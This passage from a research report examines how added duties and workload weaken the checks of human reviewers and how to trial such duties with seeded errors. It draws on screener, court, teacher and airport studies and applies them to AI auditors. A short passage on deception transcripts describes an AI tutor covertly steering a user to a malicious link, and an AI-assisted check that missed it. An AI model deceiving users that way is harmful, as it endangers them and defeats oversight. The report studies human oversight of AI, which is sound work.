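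According to Tate and Yang, reviewers sometimes have to "let it go" because they can't keep up. This could mean that they read less, skip some reports or stop objecting to faults they consider minor. The article doesn't measure how often this happens or how many errors get through.

The article also describes a slower effect of overload. Experts burn out and leave, and the organisation may replace them with junior staff who trust AI-written text more and sign it off quickly. A study that followed only the reviewers who stayed would not detect the resulting drop in thoroughness, because they might be checking as carefully as ever.

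## How far these findings apply to people auditing AI outputs

Much of the best evidence on workload comes from people who check other people's work, such as patent examiners and appeal judges. AI auditors, meaning anyone whose job is to judge whether an AI's outputs are right, may react to added work in the same way, depending on what the outputs and their errors are like. The table compares six conditions that could change how much harm the added work does.

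| Condition | Screeners, moderators and inspectors | AI auditors | Likely effect on the harm from added load | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How rare errors are | Often common | Common in some jobs, very rare in others | Unclear for the miss rate, but fewer errors to miss | Good on rarity, weak on rarity combined with load |
| How plausible errors look | Often visible, like a warm refrigerator | Often fluent and well presented | Larger, unless even a full check would fail | Some experiments, none that varied load |
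| Whether the truth can be looked up | Usually, in records or by measuring | Easy for figures, hard for expert questions | Larger when looking it up takes long | Good for patent examiners, indirect for AI |
| How soon mistakes come back | Months later or never | Seconds later, if a test fails, or never | Unclear | Laboratory studies that point both ways |
| Whether volume can grow without limit | Limited by callers and businesses, less so for moderators | Can grow at little cost | Larger | Records from one software company |
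| Whether many items share one fault | Seldom | Often | Smaller if one objection fixes them all | Mostly reasoning |

### When errors are rare

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

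As in Lijo's example, reviewers can miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare and still let fewer through. People would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images when targets are common and only 3 when they are rare. But the rare errors may be the serious ones. An auditor who sees wrong figures every day may see a sabotaged output only once in several years. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs found that people were especially likely to miss exceedingly rare items.

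The studies of inspectors and screeners provide little evidence about how workload affects reviewers when problems are rare. Food inspectors found more than two violations per visit on average, and child-protection staff accepted nearly half of the reports they were free to reject. Someone watching for harmful actions by an AI agent may see thousands of harmless ones before a harmful one.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in the evidence people demanded, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average shift.

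Whether time pressure makes the effect worse is less clear. Caruso and colleagues expected a larger shift in the threshold in tasks with short time limits, but found no reliable difference. Those tasks often have simpler images too, which could hide a difference. Looking at a picture for a few seconds is very different from reading a long draft, so these experiments can't show how much an added duty would harm an auditor's search for rare errors.

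Most attempts to correct the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven later attempts by Wolfe and others, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, but they also caused more false alarms. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) offers more hope, because it found that people could correct many of their misses if they had a chance to change a hasty response. An undo button would be a simple remedy, but it would only help reviewers who realise they have made a mistake.

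Another remedy is to add known targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and gave feedback on those, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without more false alarms. A single block of extra displays, half of them with a T, worked about as well.

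The extra targets have to resemble the real ones, though. When students looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the extra displays. An auditor who practices on invented references may therefore become no better at spotting wrong drug doses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives another reason for caution, as it found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

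Adding known errors also takes up time and can easily become an added duty itself. The extra displays raised the share with a T from 10% to 25%. If 10 of an auditor's 1,000 outputs are faulty, raising that share to 25% would take 320 planted errors, or almost a third more outputs to check. A smaller number might still help.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people. If boredom causes most misses, a short, easy second task might even help, as it did for drivers on a monotonous road.

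### When the AI knows more than the auditor

A food inspector can put a thermometer in a refrigerator, but an auditor reading a confidently worded legal answer may not know where to look for a mistake. Cutting review time doesn't always do more harm when errors are harder to find. In the earlier example, cutting a check from seven minutes to five raised the miss rate from 11% to 18%. If each error took twice as long to find, the same cut would raise the miss rate from 28% to 40%. If each took twenty times as long, the miss rate would rise only from 88% to 91%, because the seven-minute check would already miss most errors.

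*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a situation close to this last case. It is a study of *scalable oversight*, or research into how people can check AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

Participants first gave their own estimate, then saw an answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that was right on 75% of the questions. The researchers told them the model was right most of the time. Participants then spent about 20 minutes on each question looking for evidence online before giving a final estimate.

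After this research, people in the control group got 74% right, no better than if they had accepted every AI answer. The research raised their confidence in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as a sign that the AI was correct, which is a poor inference for someone who doesn't know what such evidence would look like.

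The other group also received an AI-written list of questions to guide their research, which resembles a duty an organisation might add to improve checking. They got 73% right, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. For the AI's wrong answers, experts judged only 39% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the extra mental load may also have led people to follow the list mechanically.

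If 20 minutes of research doesn't help people catch errors on certain questions, an added duty that takes ten of those minutes may do little harm. But a manager who tested the duty on those questions could wrongly conclude that the auditors had time to spare, when they caught few errors even without the duty.

A human and an AI can also do well together without the human checking the AI's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and accepts the AI's answers to the rest, 75% of which are right. Together they get 85% right. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an influential earlier experiment and concluded that this strategy probably explained some of its success.

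In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked at what people could add to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The questions covered general knowledge, long texts and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The AI got 69% right, compared with 50% for the majority answer of a few people. The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions, which is less than a third of the AI's mistakes.

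Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of help on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Some people saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. For others, the AI split each question into smaller ones for them to work on, then combined the results.

| Kind of help | Accuracy where the AI was right (46 questions) | Accuracy where the AI was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
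| None from the researchers | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| The AI's two most likely answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

People clearly did better after seeing the AI's answers when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the small improvement could be due to chance, and people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Those who rejected the wrong suggestions were right only 29% of the time, so making people less deferential would not have corrected most of these answers. The participants were not experts, and experts might have done much better on the specialist questions.

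### Whether people correct a machine as readily as a person

The emissions experiment left open whether people correct a machine less readily than a colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and then gave their own mark.

The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark of 5 came from either a colleague or an AI. The mark was too harsh in one version, where four of the student's five answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. Teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so they didn't need to find the mistakes themselves.

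When a mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it set their own marks an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.6 points for teachers who thought an AI had given it. This unadjusted difference of 0.20 points is an increase of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate a difference of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which they report as a 22% increase. When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no clear difference.

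The published result measures how far teachers' marks were from the fair mark, not how many teachers corrected the harsh one, although Monash Business School's summary of the study, *AI blind spot*, describes them as less likely to correct it. The suggested mark was three points too harsh, and teachers left roughly half of that error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it. The label showing who had given the mark made less difference than teachers' general reluctance to move far from it.

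The reason for the difference is uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to teachers seeing a strict AI as competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI less able than the human colleague in both versions, and the teachers gave these ratings only after marking the exercise.

The experiment is good evidence that the supposed source of an error can matter, but not that people always defer to machines. At the software company, reviewers left slightly more comments on AI-written code than on other code. Goulas and colleagues didn't vary teachers' workload, and they think time pressure could either increase teachers' reliance on the AI or lead them to use their own judgement more.

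### Late feedback, growing volume and shared faults

A programmer who makes a mistake may see a test fail within seconds, but an auditor who approves a misleading medical summary may never learn of the error. An added duty should be more dangerous when feedback is late, because neither the auditor nor her manager will notice that her checks have got worse.

However, quick feedback has a drawback when errors are rare. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the threshold when people learned the right answer after every search. Most of the time, the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find, so people probably learned to expect nothing. Summaries after a block of searches had no clear effect, but all the evidence on them came from one publication.

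In some sorting tasks without feedback, people widen a category as examples of it become rarer. An auditor who flags rude chatbot replies might similarly start to flag merely blunt ones as the chatbot improves. She could then flag the same share of replies even though her standard had changed, which would make the effect of added workload harder to see.

An existing duty can become harmful when volume grows, even if the duty itself stays the same. In the earlier example, the reviewer had time for the two-minute form with 40 items a day but not with 60. The number of restaurants in a city grows slowly, whereas an AI can produce 20 more drafts in minutes. Moderators are more like AI auditors in this respect, because software finds much of the material they check.

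Added workload could matter less when many outputs share the same fault. One badly written instruction can put the same mistake into thousands of AI outputs, but a single report from an auditor may be enough to get them all corrected. Suppose an auditor has a 10% chance of catching the fault in each output. On average, she misses it in nine outputs before she catches it. If extra work halves her chance to 5%, the average rises to 19. Both numbers are small compared with the thousands of outputs the organisation could correct after she reports the fault.

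This calculation depends on every output giving her a fresh chance to notice the fault. If she doesn't know that a certain kind of reference is suspicious, she will probably miss it every time. Someone also has to trace her objection to its cause before the fault can be fixed. Allegheny County's screeners often worked around faulty risk scores, but that didn't repair the tool. Requiring extra paperwork for every objection would be particularly harmful here, because the organisation would receive fewer reports of a fault that it could fix everywhere at once.

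### Applying the appeals-court result to an AI auditor

In two US appeals courts, a workload surge of at least 40% lowered judges' reversal rate for unrelated civil rulings by about four percentage points. The table lists what would have to be true for an organisation to expect the same effect if it gave its AI auditors a second queue that added 40% to their work.

| Assumption | Support | Reason |
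|---|---|---|
| The extra work caused the fall in reversals | Mostly supported | The main alternatives fit poorly, but only two courts had the surge |
| Auditors have no spare time or new colleagues to absorb the work | Depends on the workplace | Managers can check this from working hours and staffing |
| Objecting takes more work than approving | Often supported | Reversals require a written opinion, and many auditors can approve with a click |
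| The AI's outputs stay the same | Often false | Civil appeals changed little, but a new model can change outputs overnight |
| Auditors defer to an AI as judges defer to trial judges | Mixed | Teachers deferred more to an AI only when its mark was harsh |
| Fewer objections mean more missed errors | Unsupported, even in the courts | Nobody knows which of the rulings were wrong |
| The effect is equally large | Unsupported | Appeals and AI outputs take very different amounts of time |

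The result therefore supports the prediction that a large second queue should lead to fewer objections if approving takes less work than objecting and the auditors have no time to spare. The four-point drop doesn't carry over, because an auditor who objects to 3% of outputs can't object to four percentage points fewer. The courts' reversal rates fell by roughly 30% to 40%, and a proportional fall would take the auditor from 3% to about 2%. A manager could easily mistake that change for an improvement in the AI.

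### Software that helps the auditor

People auditing AI outputs can use software that the judges and food inspectors in these studies lacked. It can compare every figure in a draft with its source, run tests on code, or ask the AI the same question 20 times and pass only the doubtful answers to a person. Fatigue and long queues don't make these checks less thorough. If software does most of the checking, adding to the auditor's workload might do much less harm than the older studies suggest.

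A busy auditor may do better by relying more on a good AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight.

An effect measured in one job may not be the same size in another, and the evidence that software can help reviewers also depends heavily on the task. In one analysis by Xu and colleagues, the AI's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time. On transcripts with possible deception, this figure fell to about 50%, so software that used the AI's confidence to choose which of those transcripts a person should read would do no better than choosing at random.

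Across all the questions, combining human and AI answers in this way raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, and the study was far too small to tell whether such a slight gain was real. An AI checker may also have the same blind spots as the AI it checks.

Splitting questions into smaller ones helped with long reading passages but failed on every deception transcript in the test. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The software split the conversation into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

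People without this help judged 83% of conversations of that kind correctly, about the same as the AI's 82%. They tended to notice social manipulation that the AI missed, while the AI detected technical threats such as disguised links. Here an added duty could lead reviewers to miss errors that the software wouldn't catch. The older findings are therefore least useful for outputs that software can test reliably, such as calculations, and more useful where the final judgement still depends on a person.

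Software can also change which items reach the auditor. Suppose she checks 60 outputs a day, 40 easy ones that take 5 minutes each and 20 hard ones that take 11. If software handles the easy ones, she saves 200 minutes. If her organisation then replaces them with 40 more hard ones, she has 660 minutes of work in a 420-minute day.

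## How to test an added duty before making it permanent

An organisation can test whether a new duty weakens its reviewers' checks by first giving the duty to only some reviewers. Suppose it wants reviewers to fill in a two-minute form for every AI draft. It randomly picks half of them to fill in the form for two months, while the other half work as before. Random selection should put similar numbers of careful and careless reviewers in each group, and a busy month or a new version of the AI will affect both groups alike.

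The core check has to stay the same. Both groups need the same mix of drafts, the same tools and the same daily target. If the organisation introduces an AI checker along with the form, it will learn only their combined effect.

The test should measure how many seeded errors reviewers miss, how often they object to sound drafts, how long they spend on each draft and how many drafts they leave unreviewed. The first two measures together help to show whether reviewers have become worse at detecting errors or more reluctant to object. A seeded error should count as missed even if the reviewer never opened the draft. Otherwise, reviewers who keep up by approving a quarter of their drafts unread could look as good as those who read everything.

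A small team can assign the duty by week instead. Each reviewer fills in the form in randomly chosen weeks, so the organisation can compare each person's reviews with and without it. Different reviewers should have the form in different weeks, because one unusual week could distort the result if the whole team switched together. The weakness of this design is that habits carry over. A reviewer who learns to skim during a week with the form may keep skimming in the next week without it, which would make the form look less harmful than it is.

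### Why the trial needs seeded errors

To detect a rise in the miss rate from 11% to 18%, the effect of the form in the earlier example, a trial needs about 393 errors in each group. If 1% of outputs are faulty, each group would have to review about 39,300 outputs to encounter that many errors. Somebody would then have to recheck every output to learn which errors the reviewers had missed. At seven minutes per output, rechecking would take almost 4,600 hours per group.

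Seeded errors make the recheck unnecessary because the organisation already knows where they are. If it plants an error in 2% of outputs, a reviewer who checks 60 a day will receive 20 of them in about 17 working days.

Planting errors in live work is safe only if the errors can't reach anyone. A wrong drug dose should exist only in the copy that the physician sees, and the software should restore the original draft as soon as she decides. She or a colleague then has to check the original, so each planted error adds work, and both groups should get the same number.

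Seeding also raises the share of faulty outputs, in this example from 1% to about 3%. Because of the low-prevalence effect, the trial may understate the miss rate in ordinary work. The comparison between groups is still fair, though the form might do more or less harm once the seeded errors are gone.

Most ordinary outputs are sound, so testers can use flags on them to count false alarms. But some of these flags may catch real errors, so an expert should check the flagged outputs without knowing which group the reviewer was in.

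### How many errors and reviewers are enough

Let p1 and p2 be the miss rates without and with the form. The number of seeded errors each group needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (its *power*). With p1 at 0.11 and p2 at 0.18, n is about 393.

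This formula applies only if the results are independent, as they would be if a different person checked each error. But a careless reviewer misses many of the errors she gets, so 20 results from her are less informative than results from 20 people. If each reviewer sees m seeded errors and results from the same reviewer have a correlation of ρ (rho), the required number of errors is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 770 seeded errors and 39 reviewers.

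| Seeded errors per reviewer | Reviewers per group if the correlation is 0.05 | Reviewers per group if it is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 47 |
| 20 | 39 | 28 |
| 50 | 28 | 16 |
| 100 | 24 | 12 |

Extra seeded errors only partly make up for having too few reviewers. If the correlation is 0.05, a trial with fewer than 20 reviewers per group can't reach 80% power, however many errors it uses. A team of that size would do better to have each reviewer use the form in some weeks and not in others, because lasting differences between reviewers then cancel out. About 20 reviewers in total could be enough if each saw 20 seeded errors with the form and 20 without. This assumes that habits don't carry over between weeks with and without the form, and that the form affects everyone about equally.

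A trial that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that the form is harmless. If both groups missed 11% in a trial of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still include a rise of about four percentage points. Detecting a rise from 11% to 14% would take about 1,900 seeded errors per group, before allowing for the correlation. The organisation should decide in advance how large a rise it would accept.

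### What airports have learned from seeding

Airports have used seeded errors for years. *Threat image projection* software inserts pictures of guns, bombs and knives into X-ray images of passengers' bags, typically in 1% to 4% of them. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software shows whether it was an inserted picture. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without it. At a rate of 2.9%, this adds up to 29 extra looks per 1,000 bags.

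The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses the system to monitor screeners, keep them attentive and give them practice with items they rarely see. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in *Aviation Security* (2016) that managers must check the results every month and retrain anyone who scores below a target. But it found that airports weren't sending complete results to the national database, which limited the TSA's ability to use them to improve training. In a trial, missing results would be a particular problem if they came mostly from the busiest days.

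Performance on false threats predicts performance on real objects. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Each one-standard-deviation increase in a screener's hit rate on false threats was associated with nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. However, screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the false ones. Seeded errors are therefore better for comparing groups than for estimating how many real errors get through.

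Buser and colleagues also found that it took about 100 false threats per screener for scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the same formula, scores based on 20 false threats would have a reliability of only about 0.3. A trial with 20 seeded errors per reviewer can compare two groups, but its scores are too unreliable for judging individuals.

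The same figures imply a correlation of about 0.02 between results from the same screener, so the 0.05 used above may be a cautious value. People who check long documents could differ more from one another than airport screeners do, and a short pilot would give the organisation its own estimate.

Seeded errors can also become too easy. Over four years, the screeners' hit rate rose, perhaps because they became more skilled or just learned to recognise the pictures. The number of false threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 also roughly doubled, from 93 to 189, probably because so many screeners were scoring near the maximum. An organisation that keeps seeding after its trial should regularly replace the errors that almost everyone catches.

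Some false threats look artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 professional screeners examine 600 such images, with and without the threat. About one image in six had a visible flaw of this kind. The researchers estimated that removing the flaws would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. A bigger problem was that the software often put threats in simple, nearly empty bags. Without those images, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. An organisation that plants all its wrong figures in short, tidy drafts would similarly overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

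False alarms are also hard to measure from airport data. Screeners send bags to a manual search for reasons such as too much liquid, so the share of bags searched isn't a false-alarm rate. An airport could measure that rate by inserting whole images of bags known to be harmless.

### An airport trial of longer shifts

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes a close precedent for the trial. European rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, after which screeners take a break or change tasks. The researchers randomly assigned airport screeners either to this limit or to sessions of up to 60 minutes. For four months, they measured how often screeners detected fake threats and rejected bags, and how long they spent on each image. The aviation authorities allowed the trial on condition that the researchers monitored detection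 regularly and stopped at once if security was at risk. A trial of an added duty should have a similar rule.

In the longer sessions, hit rates held steady when the load was low or average. When it was high, screeners sped up as the session went on and missed more threats. Buser and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez. When screeners in that study examined more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 87% after 30 minutes, so their miss rate more than doubled. An added duty that looks harmless in a quiet month could therefore make reviewers miss more errors in a busy one, so the trial should include both.

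The trial also had weaknesses that another organisation could avoid. Screeners could stop early if they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes, so the results for the later minutes may come mostly from people who still felt fresh. The researchers also left out anyone who completed fewer than eight sessions. In a trial of an added duty, this could hide harm if the duty caused some people to review very little, so the analysis should include everyone the computer assigned. The researchers didn't assign the load at random either, and it depended partly on how fast each screener chose to work.

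### Ways to add the duty at less cost

If the trial shows the form does harm, the organisation can look for a way to get the information that takes less of the reviewer's time. The table compares the options for a reviewer who has 420 minutes a day for 60 drafts and a form that takes two minutes per draft. It assumes another person would need five minutes to read each draft before filling in its form.

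| Way to add the form | Minutes for each check | Cost each day |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to the existing work | 5 | More missed errors |
| Give it to someone else | 7 | 420 minutes of that person's time |
| Apply it to a random tenth of drafts | 6.8 | Less precise results |
| Protect time for it with extra staff | 7 | 120 minutes of extra reviewing time |
| Drop another two-minute task from each draft | 7 | Whatever the dropped task achieved |
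| Cap the reviewer's volume at 46 drafts | 7 | 14 drafts left for someone else or for later |

Giving the form to someone else protects the reviewer but takes a lot of extra work if that person has to start from scratch. It makes more sense when the other person has to do the work anyway, as Illinois investigators do when they repeat the hotline screeners' search of a family's history. The evidence for this option is mostly theoretical. It comes from Holmström and Milgrom's model and a proposal that Beck and colleagues didn't test.

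Applying the form to a random sample of drafts is probably the best option when the organisation only wants to know how often something happens. The reviewer's miss rate would stay at about 11%, by the same formula as before. Ten reviewers who each fill in six forms a day would produce 1,200 a month, enough to estimate a 5% rate of invented details to within about 1.2 percentage points. The software should pick the drafts, because reviewers might choose the easiest ones. Sampling doesn't work for a duty that protects each case, such as checking a patient's allergies.

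This case for sampling is based on arithmetic, but one study suggests that reviewers might also welcome it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. These findings are participants' opinions about the core check and don't show how many errors they missed.

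Protecting time for the duty has the best indirect support, because the patent examiners approved weaker applications when they had fewer hours. Extra staff restore the lost time but don't prevent interruptions, so the organisation could set aside a quiet hour for the forms. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, compared 1,482 screeners' results at noisy checkpoints with their results in a quiet remote room. The odds of detecting a false threat were about 11% higher in the quiet room, which would lower a miss rate of 11% to about 10%. This benefit was small compared with the differences between screeners, and the researchers didn't assign the rooms at random.

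Dropping another task works best when the new duty makes that task unnecessary. Grimon and Mills's trial of a risk score is encouraging, but replacing one form with another may not bring the same benefit.

The evidence for capping volume is also mostly theoretical. *Flow-by-Flow* recommends capping the total load instead of the number of items, because a patent application with three claims takes far less work than one with fifty. In its simulations, a cap combined with a charge for heavier submissions delayed reviewer overload by a median of three years, compared with only adding reviewing capacity. The simulations used assumed growth rates, and in most of them the advantage disappeared if the effect on load faded within about six years. The New York caseload study found no clear benefit from more time per case, but it didn't test a cap.

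The organisation can test the most promising option by adding a third group to its trial. For example, one group could work as before, one could fill in every form, and one could fill in forms for a random tenth of drafts.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when they go wrong, stay aware of the risk of relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

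In the text adopted in 2024, neither article limits how many outputs a person may check, how long she may work without a break or what other duties she may have. The closest rule, in Article 14, requires at least two people, with some exceptions, to confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. An organisation that gives overseers too little time could arguably be failing to support them, but the Act doesn't define how much time is enough. European aviation law is much more specific and sets a 20-minute limit, though Buser and colleagues believe this figure came from general research on vigilance and suggest that 30 or 40 minutes might also be safe.

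Neither article applies yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry.
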